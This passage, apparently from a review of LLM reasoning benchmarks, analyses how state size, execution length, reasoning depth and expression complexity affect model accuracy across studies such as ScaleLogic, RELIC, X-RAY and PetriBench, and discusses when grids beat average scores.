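The two-, three- and four-dimensional grids have 256, 252 and 256 cells, so the number of possible states hardly changes, but the connections between cells do. A cell has 3.75 neighbours on average in two dimensions and 6 in four, and its position takes four numbers to write instead of two. Here are GPT-5.6 Sol's results at three lengths, in percent, with 64 problems per result.

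| Events | Two dimensions | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 94 | 95 |
| 8 | 94 | 73 | 59 |
| 16 | 77 | 33 | 27 |

A small difference in accuracy at every event could explain why the dimensions seem not to matter after one event and to matter a great deal after 16. An accuracy of 98.3% per event gives 77% after 16 events, and 92.1% gives 27%. With 64 problems, those per-event accuracies would give about 63 and 59 correct answers after one event, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 62 and 61. The one-event cells are too small to rule this explanation out, so the results don't establish that the dimensions cause trouble only in long histories.

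In a separate study, Xu and colleagues tested four of the eight families on grids that varied history length and the amount of work in each event. Each cell had only eight problems. When four of the eight are answered correctly, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 22% to 78%, so most differences between neighbouring cells could be due to chance.

The results for MIX are clearer. Raising the target from 6 to 30 updated cells per event made the reference program read about five times as many cell values. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight one-event problems at each of the three workloads. With 64 events, it solved five of eight at the smallest workload but none at the larger two. When Xu and colleagues combined the results for lengths from 8 to 64 events, every model did worse at the largest workload than at the smallest in both MIX and LAYER. PAINT showed no consistent trend, and in REFLECT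 the medium workload was sometimes harder than the largest.

Even where accuracy is zero, answers can also differ greatly in how wrong they are. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 24 MOVE problems and none of the 24 LAYER problems at 64 events, but its typical MOVE answer had 9.5 wrong cells out of about 256, compared with 103 for its typical LAYER answer.

### Why 13% instead of 4%?

GPT-5.6 Sol got 183 of 192 right (95%) after one event. If it had the same chance of handling every later event correctly, its accuracy after 64 events would be (183/192)^64, or 4.6%. It actually got 25 of 192 right, or 13%.

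| Events | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 95% | 76% | 45% | 30% | 13% |
| Prediction from one-event accuracy | 95% | 68% | 46% | 22% | 5% |

Part of the gap could be sampling error. The one-event score is based on only nine failures, and its 95% interval runs from about 91% to 98%. Raising those limits to the 64th power gives a predicted accuracy of 0.3% to 20% after 64 events, and a per-event accuracy of 96.9% would produce the observed 13%. But 96.9% would also predict 60% after 16 events, well above the measured 45%, so no single per-event accuracy fits the whole curve.

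The SET events also make the simple prediction too low. The first event in every history is one of the eight main operations, so the one-event score includes no SET events. The 64-event histories contain 12 SETs in most families, 19 in MOVE and 32 in COMPRESS. If the model makes no mistakes on SETs, the prediction rises from 4.6% to about 10%, which closes most of the gap to the observed 13%.

That correction can't fully explain the results, because it predicts the wrong distribution of successes across families. RELABEL accounts for 16 of the 25 correct answers at 64 events, and COMPRESS for another eight. The other six families together produced one correct answer in 144 attempts, while the corrected prediction would be about 13. Accuracy per event must differ greatly between families. RELABEL's 16 out of 24 would require about 99.4% per event, even if SET events count as much as the others.

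The overall curve levels off because it combines two families that GPT-5.6 Sol could sometimes follow for 64 events and six that it almost never could. RELABEL may be easy partly because of how Xu and colleagues generated it. They usually avoided new values that would join an area to its neighbours, so only 4.3% of recolourings left an area touching another with the same value.

Later events might also erase earlier mistakes. Xu and colleagues ran a related check, skipping the main operations in the first half of each 64-event history and carrying out everything else. This still gave the right final grid in three of the 192 histories, all of them RELABEL histories. A model could therefore occasionally succeed without following the early events, but too rarely to explain most of the 25 correct answers.

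### What run time can stand for

ChomskyBench, from April 2026, found that models tended to get problems wrong more often when a reference program took longer to solve them.

Run time is a reasonable substitute for the number of operations when the program, the processor and the kind of problem stay the same, but it doesn't show why a problem takes longer. A program that updates 10 cells 100 times and one that updates 100 cells 10 times both make 1,000 cell updates, and they could take equally long. A grid of execution length against state-space size would put them in different places.

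Run time is less useful for comparing different kinds of problem. Grid-Bench's results illustrate this with a measure that doesn't depend on the processor, the number of cell values the reference program reads. In a two-dimensional history of 64 events, the program reads about 8,200 values for COMPRESS and about 3,100 for MIX at the standard workload. Yet over all histories of 8 to 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more COMPRESS problems (63 of 96) than MIX problems (24 of 96), although more reads went with lower accuracy within MIX.

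A correlation with run time also doesn't show that a model performs the same operations as the program. Problems that take the program longer often have longer prompts or answers, either of which could make a model fail. To test whether execution length is the cause, a designer needs to hold prompt and answer length fixed and count steps directly.

### The same machine, a different question

Even when a machine's size and number of steps are fixed, difficulty can depend on what the model has to find out. In *TempoBench*, Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025) compared two tasks on the same runs of the same machines, which had 7 to 69 states and ran for 3 to 15 steps. In the simulation task, the model received the inputs and had to give the output and next state at each step. In the other task, it saw a finished run and had to identify the smallest set of inputs that were necessary for an output.

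The example is a program that handles proposed software changes. On the first day, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the change proceeds to review. Both inputs were necessary, because the program would have put the change on hold if either had been missing. On the second day, the tests fail, nobody approves, and the program outputs "hold". But from the review state, it outputs "hold" whatever the inputs are, so neither input was necessary. A model that only reports what happened on the second day gets the question wrong.

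The table gives the accuracy per step, in percent, for six model configurations. The last column covers only steps where at least one input was necessary.

| Model | Simulation | Necessary causes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 77.8 | 24.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3 | 21.0 |

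Including the other steps can make scores on causes misleading. When Holzer and colleagues included them, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning scored 79.2% on causes, slightly above its simulation score. A small Llama model scored 78.2% by answering "no constraints" at every step, which was usually right, but it scored zero on the steps in the table's last column.

The models usually failed by naming too many inputs. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 copied the whole condition for the machine's move on about 74% of the steps where some input mattered. Because an answer with one unnecessary input counts as completely wrong, the gap between the columns looks larger than it would under a more lenient score. Even so, only about 65% of the inputs DeepSeek R1 named on those steps were necessary, and it missed more than a third of the necessary ones.

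Holzer and colleagues conclude that finding causes is a different ability from simulating a machine. But part of the gap could also arise because finding causes can require far more execution, even with the same number of states and the same trace length. With three inputs and ten steps, there are 30 ways to change a single input, and a solver that tries them all has to rerun the machine for at least some of the steps each time. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing short cause-finding problems with simulations that require equally many steps.

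The newest models in the comparison are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, so the size of the gap may be out of date. Later models can do well on some questions that can't be answered by simulating a single run. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 91.0% of PetriBench's hard L4 liveness questions, where the model has to decide whether a transition can always fire again. However, those are yes-or-no questions about different machines, and a model can answer them without identifying a minimal set of causes.

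## What have grids of reasoning depth and expression complexity found?

Models do worse both as chains of inference get longer and as the formulas in a problem get more complex. It's less clear whether the two difficulties make each other worse. Only one of the five studies below fits an interaction to accuracy, and there are reasons to doubt its estimate.

### ScaleLogic builds proofs backwards

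ScaleLogic is a problem generator that controls a problem's reasoning depth and which logical operators it may use. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how much training a model needs at each depth. The model reads a shuffled list of facts and rules and picks the only one of four candidate conclusions that follows from them.

The generator starts from a conclusion, say "Alice is a mammal", and creates a rule that leads to it, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal". It then creates rules that lead to "Alice has fur" and "Alice is a vertebrate", and continues until the longest chain has the requested depth. The statements that no rule leads to go into the prompt as facts. The actual problems use random five-letter strings instead of words like "mammal", so knowing about animals doesn't help.

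Every new premise uses a property that appears nowhere else in the problem, so each conclusion has only one derivation. This avoids the kind of unplanned shortcut that Juran and colleagues found in other datasets.

The generator also builds a complete proof for each of the three wrong answers, then breaks it by removing a randomly chosen fact or rule or, if the logic includes "not", by reversing a statement. A wrong answer therefore has almost as much apparent support as the right one.

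Wang and colleagues used five logics. The simplest allows only "if ... then" rules with one premise, which makes the task equivalent to finding a path through a graph. Rameshkumar and colleagues' 2025 study of lookahead and branching used the same kind of problem. Each of the other four logics adds one operator to the logic before it, in the order "and", "not", "or" and "for all".

The generator has to treat "or" specially, because if Alice is a pet and every pet is a cat or a dog, it doesn't follow that Alice is a cat. When a proof depends on her being a cat, the generator adds either a statement that she isn't a dog or a rule, such as "every dog is a mammal", so that both options lead to the same later conclusion.

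Allowing "and" could also make proofs much larger. If every rule had two premises, a proof of depth 12 would contain 4,095 rules. ScaleLogic therefore caps the number of rules. It always extends the deepest branch first, so a proof reaches its full depth before it hits the cap.

### How training cost grows with depth

Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each combination of logic and maximum depth. They used reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded only a correct final answer in the right format. They then counted the training steps, T, that each copy needed to get 90% of new problems right. In every logic, T grew as a power of the maximum depth, D:

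T = a · D^γ

The constant a and the exponent γ differ between logics. The table lists the exponents and how much more training deeper problems take.

| Operators allowed | γ | Training at twice the depth | At four times the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| if-then | 1.05 | × 2.1 | × 4.3 |
| adding "and" | 1.67 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| adding "not" | 1.77 | × 3.4 | × 12 |
| adding "or" | between 1.77 and 2.60 | × 3.4 to 6.1 | × 12 to 37 |
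| adding "for all" | 2.60 | × 6.1 | × 37 |

These figures measure how much training a model needs to reach 90% accuracy. Each point on the surface is a different model that has just reached 90%, so accuracy is the same everywhere by design. A high exponent means that a model needs much more training to reach 90% on deep problems than on shallow ones, not that a trained model will fail on the deep ones.

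The exponent also depends on the training method. With "and" allowed, it was 1.33 when training moved gradually from shallow problems to deep ones, 1.70 when it mixed all depths evenly, and 2.36 when it used only the deepest problems. That range is wider than the gap between the exponents for the simplest logic and the one with "not". The exponent ranged from 1.65 to 2.05 across learning algorithms.

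The power law fits better than an exponential curve, with R² above 0.99 in every logic. However, each curve covers only a few depths, and most come from single training runs. The curves also measure training in steps, and a step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers, so the exponents for compute could be different.

The 90% threshold may be easier to reach than it sounds. The test problems came from the same configuration as the training problems. If the test set also had the even mix of depths, a model trained up to depth 20 could reach 90% while failing every problem at depths 19 and 20.

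Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy in the richest logic at depths beyond those used in training. Models trained on deeper problems could solve deeper new ones, but even those trained up to depths 12 and 14 did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth. Six frontier models not trained on ScaleLogic also did much worse at large depths.

Training on the puzzles also improved average accuracy on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 60.1% with the richest logic, but levelled off at around 52% with the two simplest. The richest logic also had longer training, which could account for part of the difference. When each logic had about 100 training steps, the gain still rose from 2.3 points with the simplest logic to 6.3 with the richest.

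### Nine sweeps through algebra

Patil and colleagues tested seven models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, on algebra problems that varied in nine ways, one at a time. In their main finding, all seven models scored 100% on sums of up to 12 single-digit products, such as 6·7 + 5·3 + 8·4, and 0% on sums of 30 or more. The largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the researchers conclude that the limit comes from the transformer architecture, which has no dedicated store for intermediate results.

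The thresholds may not be identical, since the study tested only 12, 20, 25 and 30 products. A model that began to fail at 21 products would look the same as one that began to fail at 25.

The samples may also be very small. If each level had 50 problems, as the paper states, every score would be an even percentage, but the paper reports scores of 17%, 25% and 67%. It also mentions 50 problems per dimension, which would leave about six for each of the eight nesting depths. Scores of 17% and 67% match one and four correct out of six. On that count, each of the 14 product-sum levels would have only three or four problems, and a model that solves four out of four could have a true accuracy as low as 51%. The collapse itself is still unlikely to be due to chance, because all seven models show it.

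Every model scored zero at every level from 30 to 200 products, which looks odd because an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.5% of the true value. A sum of 200 products comes to about 5,000, so a model could leave out an average-sized product and still be marked right. If the digits are spread evenly from 1 to 9, answering 5,000 every time would be right on about 7% of the 200-product problems. Missing or cut-off answers would explain the zeros better than small arithmetic mistakes.

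A shared limit on output length could produce this pattern. The prompt instructed the models to solve each problem step by step, and longer sums take more text. If all seven models had the same limit, they would run out of tokens at roughly the same number of products, regardless of model size. The paper doesn't state an output limit or report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

The task also doesn't require a model to store 30 results at once, because it can work out one product at a time and add each to a running total. In the same study, Qwen3 235B correctly answered more than 40% of sums of 101 single-digit numbers. GPT-5, which is also a transformer, could look up and add more than 2,000 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test, so the architecture alone can't impose a limit of 30.

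Patil and colleagues give a similar explanation for nesting. All the models answered correctly up to depth 4, and only Qwen3 235B solved any problems at depth 8. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the need to hold 2^d partial results at depth d. But their generator nests expressions on one side only, as in 3+7·(6+5·(2+4)), so a model can work outwards from the innermost bracket, holding only one number at a time.

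The results for chains of dependent steps are harder to believe. GPT-4o Mini solved every four-step chain and no five-step chain, although it solved every sum of 12 products, which takes 23 operations. Faulty problems are one possible cause. A computer algebra program checked each expression before a converter rewrote it in ordinary notation, so the check would have missed any error the converter made.

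### What the sweeps leave out

The algebra study varies one property at a time, so none of its problems combine, for example, deep nesting with difficult operators. As a result, the sweeps can't estimate the interaction between any of the 36 pairs of its nine properties.

The paper nevertheless reports that large numbers are hard to multiply but easy to add, which would be an interaction between operator and number size. The table shows which of the necessary conditions the study covers.

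| | One-digit numbers | 15-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | tested | not tested |
| Multiplication | tested | tested |

To measure the interaction, a tester would compare how far the log-odds fall from one digit to 15 under multiplication with how far they fall under addition. Calculating the fall under addition requires the missing cell, 15-digit addition. Long additions are probably easier than long multiplications, but *AI-rithmetic* found that they aren't always easy.

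The operator sweep has a related problem, which is that it used only expressions with a single operation. Accuracy on these was close to 100% for nearly all 12 operators. Patil and colleagues suggest that difficult operators cause serious trouble when a problem is complex in other ways. They may well be right, but testing this would require problems that combine difficult operators with another kind of complexity.

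### X-RAY: adding conditions or changing the structure

Gao and colleagues report that models handle extra conditions on an answer better than changes to the structure of the solution space (the set of possible answers and how they depend on one another).

The example of adding conditions starts with counting the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. There are 28. The harder versions first add the condition that the digits sum to a prime number, then that they are in non-decreasing order. OpenAI's o4-mini did well on all the versions. The older GPT-4o was less reliable when there were many numbers to search, but adding the second condition didn't consistently lower its accuracy.

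An extra condition can make this problem easier, though. If a number is divisible by 3, so is the sum of its digits, and the only prime divisible by 3 is 3. That leaves only the number 3, so the count drops from 28 to 1. The shortcut doesn't work for every divisor in the experiment, but it shows that the number of conditions is a poor measure of difficulty.

The paper's example of changing the structure uses postage stamps. Suppose someone has exactly 20 stamps, each worth 1 or 5 cents, and must be able to make every amount from 1 to 80 cents. What is the smallest number of 5-cent stamps they need? With b of them, the total value is 20 + 4b cents, which must be at least 80, so b must be at least 15. Fifteen is enough, because the other five stamps, worth 1 cent each, fill the gaps between multiples of 5. With a third stamp value, two quantities can be traded against each other, and one inequality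 no longer gives the answer. Both models did worse as the number of adjustable quantities grew, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell much faster.

The version printed in the paper requires making every amount up to 100 cents, which is impossible. Making 4 cents takes four 1-cent stamps, and adding sixteen 5-cent stamps brings the total to only 84. X-RAY is supposed to reject problems without a solution, so the mistake may be in the printed example rather than in the test.

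The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because counting numbers and choosing stamps differ in many other ways. It also has no common unit for judging whether one extra condition is as large a change as one extra kind of stamp. A better test would start from the same problems, make both kinds of change, and check that a standard solver needs about the same amount of extra work for each.

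### X-RAY's heatmaps

Gao and colleagues also drew heatmaps for every pair of four measures: reasoning depth, expression complexity, execution time and state-space size. They tested eight models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), physics and chemistry. Depth and complexity were the hardest pair throughout. Accuracy usually held up when only one of them was high and fell sharply when both were, so Gao and colleagues call the interaction "multiplicative rather than additive".

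A sharp fall in accuracy in the high-depth, high-complexity corner of a heatmap isn't enough to establish that depth and complexity interact, because effects that are additive in log-odds can look the same. Many cells in that corner are also empty, because few problems are both deep and complex. The paper doesn't fit a model with an interaction term.

It's also unclear which problems the heatmaps cover. X-RAY generates variants of existing problems with controlled changes to their structure. The table gives four models' percent accuracy on the original problems, followed by their average on the variants.

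| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 / 80 | 100 / 73 | 76 / 70 | 80 / 72 |
| o4-mini | 99 / 81 | 99 / 69 | 80 / 69 | 80 / 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 / 71 | 85 / 61 | 89 / 45 | 90 / 49 |
| GPT-4o | 97 / 66 | 85 / 57 | 76 / 44 | 81 / 44 |

According to the paper, nearly every GSM8K cell was close to 100% for every model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rivalled GPT-5 on physics. Both descriptions fit the scores on the original problems, not those on the variants. If the heatmaps show the original problems, no generator controlled their depth and complexity, so problems high on both could also be longer or need more specialised knowledge.

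Some heatmaps looked like checkerboards, with high and low accuracy in neighbouring cells. The pattern was clearest for QwQ, an open reasoning model, and Gao and colleagues interpret it as a sign that step-by-step reasoning is sensitive to small changes in a problem. Chance variation in small samples can produce the same pattern. The checkerboards were almost absent on GSM8K, which had 5,876 problems and accuracy near 100%, and strongest on physics, which had 1,000 problems and lower accuracy. Chance variation would also be smallest on GSM8K and largest on physics, but it wouldn't explain why QwQ's maps were rougher than those of equally accurate models. Testing the same cells with new problems would show whether the checkerboards are due to chance.

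### Grammar size and string length

In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models a formal grammar and a string and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. Suppose S can become A B, A can become C D, and B can become E F. If C, D, E and F then become the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72, the grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72".

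One grid crossed 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that split one symbol into two, with strings of 1 to 50 symbols. Grammar size measures expression complexity only loosely, since it counts the available rules and not the operators in a formula. String length is closer to reasoning depth, but a derivation can branch, so the number of symbols isn't the length of the longest chain.

Random grammars with more rules also tend to have more symbols. To weaken this link, Petty and colleagues generated about 1,000 grammars and kept the 200 whose properties were least correlated. In this set, the number of splitting rules was almost uncorrelated with the number of symbols that can appear in a string, but it had a correlation of 0.31 with the number of intermediate symbols such as A and B.

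Eight models were tested, most of them in spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average accuracy of 70.4% when yes and no answers counted equally, compared with 50% for chance. Every model came close to chance on the largest grammars, and accuracy usually dropped fastest somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols.

The paper's regression includes an interaction between the logarithms of grammar size and string length. Its coefficient is −10.28 percentage points (p < 0.001), so making a grammar ten times larger lowers accuracy by about 10 points more if the string is also ten times longer.

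There are several reasons to be cautious about this number. It is a single value for all eight models, and it is in percentage points, not log-odds, so part of it could come from the choice of scale. The same regression shows accuracy rising with string length for five of the eight models, by as much as 41 points for each tenfold increase, even though the paper's accuracy curves fall. One likely reason is that the mix of valid and invalid strings changes with length, which would raise the accuracy of a model that favours one answer. The table also gives exactly −10.28 for GPT-4.1's grammar-size effect, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

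### Where models start guessing

Standard algorithms for the language-recognition task do work proportional to G · ℓ³, where G is the number of grammar rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Doubling the string length therefore multiplies the work by eight, while doubling the number of rules only doubles it. G · ℓ³ is 62,500 both for a grammar of 500 rules with a 5-symbol string and for a grammar of 4 rules with a 25-symbol string. If accuracy depended only on this work, those two cells of the grid would have the same accuracy.

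The length of the models' reasoning peaked on fairly short strings, at around 10% of the maximum allowed, and then declined. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models. As strings got longer, the models went from working through the rules to guessing from superficial features, such as the length of the string. GPT-5's labels matched human judgements on 83% of a sample of 62 answers. OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the only evidence of a similar change in these models is that their token use also fell.

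The accuracy surface for these models therefore doesn't show how well they could do by applying the right method carefully. A prompt or training method that kept them working through the rules might improve accuracy on longer strings without giving them new abilities. The output budget may also have affected the smallest open models' scores. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored slightly below chance, had a budget of 2,048 tokens.

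Accuracy varied widely between grammars with similar numbers of rules, and most of the models did poorly on the same ones. Some property other than size must also affect how hard a grammar is, so a third axis could be worth adding.

### The LoCM score

*Logical Phase Transitions* goes in the opposite direction and combines its measures of difficulty into one number, the Logical Complexity Metric, or LoCM. For a problem φ, it is

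LoCM(φ) = f( Σ ω(o) · freq(o, φ) + γ · h(φ) )

The sum runs over the logical operators. For each operator o, freq is the number of times it appears, and ω is its difficulty weight. h is the number of reasoning steps, and γ is the weight of each step (not the exponent from ScaleLogic). The function f is a square root, chosen because it gave the strongest correlation with accuracy. Nesting depth and the number of premises affect the score only by changing how often operators appear.

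If all the weights are 1, a problem with 14 operators and 2 steps has a score of √16 = 4, and so does a problem with 4 operators and 12 steps. A model that handles complicated statements well but does poorly on long chains would do much better on the first problem. LoCM puts both in the same bin and reports an average.

The formula also fixes the shape of every accuracy contour in advance. With these weights, an extra operator always lowers accuracy as much as an extra step, however many of each the problem already has, because the sum has no interaction between operators and steps. Taking the square root of the sum only changes the scale.

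The dataset may not be able to separate the effect of steps from that of operators. The correlation with accuracy was −0.370 for steps alone, −0.385 for operators alone, and −0.391 for both together. Since either measure predicts accuracy almost as well as the two combined, problems with more steps probably had more operators too.

### Is the collapse sudden?

*Logical Phase Transitions* compares the fall in accuracy to water freezing, with performance staying stable and then collapsing at a critical level of complexity. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the paper's 16 models, from the lowest LoCM bin to the highest. Guessing would score 33%.

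| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 54 | 37 | 39 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |

Qwen3-14B comes closest to a collapse. Its accuracy drops 25 points between bins 6 and 7, the largest drop between neighbouring bins for any of the 16 models. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini decline more gradually and are still above chance in the last bin, although the paper describes every model as collapsing sharply to chance.

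Because the score is the square root of the weighted total of operators and steps, going from a score of 2 to 3 adds 5 to that total, while going from 8 to 9 adds 17. A steady decline in accuracy per operator would therefore make these curves look steeper towards the right of the graph, whereas a true jump would still appear on any horizontal scale.

### Interactions measured and assumed

The table compares how the five studies treat interactions.

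| Study | Properties varied | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Depth and permitted operators | Measured for training steps |
| Petty and colleagues | Grammar size and string length | Measured for accuracy, with one coefficient for all models |
| Gao and colleagues | Six pairs of structural measures | Judged from heatmaps |
| Patil and colleagues | Nine properties, one at a time | Described but not tested |
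| *Logical Phase Transitions* | Operators and steps, merged | Excluded by the formula |

ScaleLogic provides the clearest evidence that depth and operators interact. γ more than doubles from the simplest logic to the richest, whereas it would be the same in every logic if depth and operators had independent effects on the logarithm of the training required. But a property that makes deep problems take more training to learn doesn't necessarily make a trained model fail on them.

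ScaleLogic's generator could also supply the problems for an accuracy grid, which none of these studies has. A tester would run one trained model on a few hundred problems at every combination of depth and logic, then check whether extra depth lowers the log-odds of a correct answer more as the logic gets richer.

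## When does a grid tell more than an average score?

Models A and B from the room puzzle both average 60 when every cell counts equally. Suppose someone's problems are mostly long routes through a few rooms, with 70% of them in the cell for 20 moves and 10 rooms and the rest spread evenly over the other eight cells. In the heavy cell, A's accuracy is 100% and B's is 20%. Across the other eight, A averages 55% and B averages 65%. The scores become

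S_A = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 55 = 86.5

S_B = 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 65 = 33.5

Moving the 70% to the opposite corner, 5 moves in 100 rooms, swaps the two scores.

### How much weight does a reversal take?

As before, a reversal requires each model to be more accurate in at least one cell. How much the weights must change depends on the size of each model's lead. Let a be A's average lead in the cells where it is ahead and b be B's average lead in the cells where B is ahead, both weighted by the mix of problems. Leaving out cells where they tie, A has the higher score when the share of problems in its own cells is more than

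b / (a + b)

PetriBench, the Petri net benchmark of Koussios and colleagues, provides a real example. These are the accuracies, in percent, of two models run at high reasoning effort on its hard tier.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReachableMarkings | 82.0 | 22.8 |
| MinimumTokenSteps | 46.5 | 76.8 |
| Average of all four task categories | 71.8 | 55.0 |

In a mix of just these two tasks, Claude Opus 5 leads when ReachableMarkings makes up more than 34% of the problems (30.3/(59.2 + 30.3)). Someone whose problems all resemble MinimumTokenSteps would lose 30 points by choosing the model with the better average.

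For other pairs of models, changing the mix of tasks could reverse the ranking only by a small margin. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Claude Opus 5 on four of the six hard tasks, by up to 14.5 points. Claude leads by 1.6 points on MinimumTokenSteps and 1.5 on L4 liveness, differences that could easily be due to chance. No mix of the six tasks would put Claude more than 1.6 points ahead, so the average is a safe guide to choosing between these two.

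Chance can also make a consistently better model look worse in some cells. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 5 points higher than another's in all 36 cells of a grid, with both near 50%. With 50 separate problems per model in each cell, the better model would score lower in about ten cells. A few such reversals in a small-sample grid are therefore weak evidence that the best model depends on the problem.

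Some published rankings depend on the weights more than others. *ReLE* (2026) compared 304 models under three weightings, which favoured general language, professional subjects or reasoning, and 65% of the models moved at least ten places. Ten places is only about 3% of the table, and some movement is mathematically expected, according to the paper. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment-banking work, tripling each category's weight in turn only swapped two models, which had scored 53.6% and 53.2%.

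### Do models' strengths diverge on harder problems?

If models that did well on one task always did equally well on the others, one number per model would be enough to reproduce every score. Principal component analysis measures how close a set of scores comes to this pattern. It finds the weighted combination of task scores that varies most between models, called the first principal component, and calculates what share of the total variation it accounts for.

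If six tasks have the same spread of scores and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + 5r)/6. It is 100% if the tasks are perfectly correlated and 17% if they are uncorrelated.

In PetriBench, the first component explained 91.7% of the variation between models on easy problems, 87.3% on medium ones and 78.9% on hard ones. By the formula above, the easy and hard figures correspond to correlations of about 0.90 and 0.75. The 95% interval for the drop from medium to hard is 6.4 to 12.2 percentage points. Koussios and colleagues conclude that task-specific strengths and weaknesses show up more as problems get harder.

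Part of the drop could instead come from weak models guessing. Many of the 36 model configurations score near 50% on the hard yes-or-no tasks, so the differences between them there are largely luck. On hard boundedness questions, the published scores have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and sampling error could produce up to 3.5. Up to 45% of the variance could therefore be noise, compared with less than 4% on the easy questions. Luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, so it lowers the first component's share, at least if the analysis gives every task the same spread.

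*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis does not model measurement error separately, whereas a latent factor model estimates an error term for each benchmark. *BenchScope* describes a similar problem at the other end of the scale. As coding agents got better at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the number of independent ways in which the benchmark separated them seemed to fall by 28%, but this trend disappeared on the 70 tasks whose variance had stayed about the same. A comparable check for PetriBench would be to repeat its analysis with only the models that score well above chance.

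Noise can't explain the reversal between Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, since each score comes from 400 questions and the gaps are 59 and 30 points. At least some strong models therefore have different strengths on hard problems. But the variance analysis compares whole tasks, so it only supports reporting tasks separately. The evidence for also reporting cells within a task comes from two heat maps, where distractors affected GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash differently.

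### When is one number enough?

PetriBench also provides a good argument for averages. Across 28 model configurations, its overall ranking has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general score based on many other benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two lists were in the same order. Anyone who only wants to know which models are generally strong would learn much the same from either list and would not need the heat maps.

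Studies of other benchmarks also find that most of the variation between models is shared across benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, though with only 19 models.

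In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how well such a shared factor predicts scores left out of the analysis. The data covered 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which involve professional or multi-step agent work. For each of those four, Zhu tried to predict the models' scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead explained 81%, but the gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The extra detail therefore added little, at least when it came from scores on other whole benchmarks.

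With 28 configurations, even a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two lists typically place a model about three positions apart. This hardly matters for separating the best models from the worst, but it can change which of two closely ranked models comes out ahead.

The strength of the shared factor also depends on which models the analysis includes. *BenchScope* found that scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning in stories, correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selection of 188 well-known ones. In Zhu's data, the main factor closely followed release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Buyers usually choose between models of similar age and price, and general progress is less useful for predicting which of those will do best on a given kind of problem.

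An average score is good enough for making a shortlist of models. If the intended problems are concentrated in one part of the grid, the individual cells matter more for choosing from that shortlist. The cells are also essential for finding out which property of a problem makes a model fail.

### Requiring success across a whole problem family

An average also can't establish whether a model has mastered a rule, because a model can score well while failing on some sizes or wordings of the same problem. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the tester defines a family of problems governed by one rule and the model passes only if it answers every problem correctly in every equivalent wording.

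Their problems are about putting people in order. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem reverses some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles them, which leaves the answer unchanged. The number of people, n, doubles from 4 to 1,024, with 200 pairs of problems at each size. This is a one-parameter sweep with two wordings at each size, so it isn't a full grid.

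Each pair of answers has three possible results. If R is the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right, then

R + D + U = 1

mean accuracy = R + U/2

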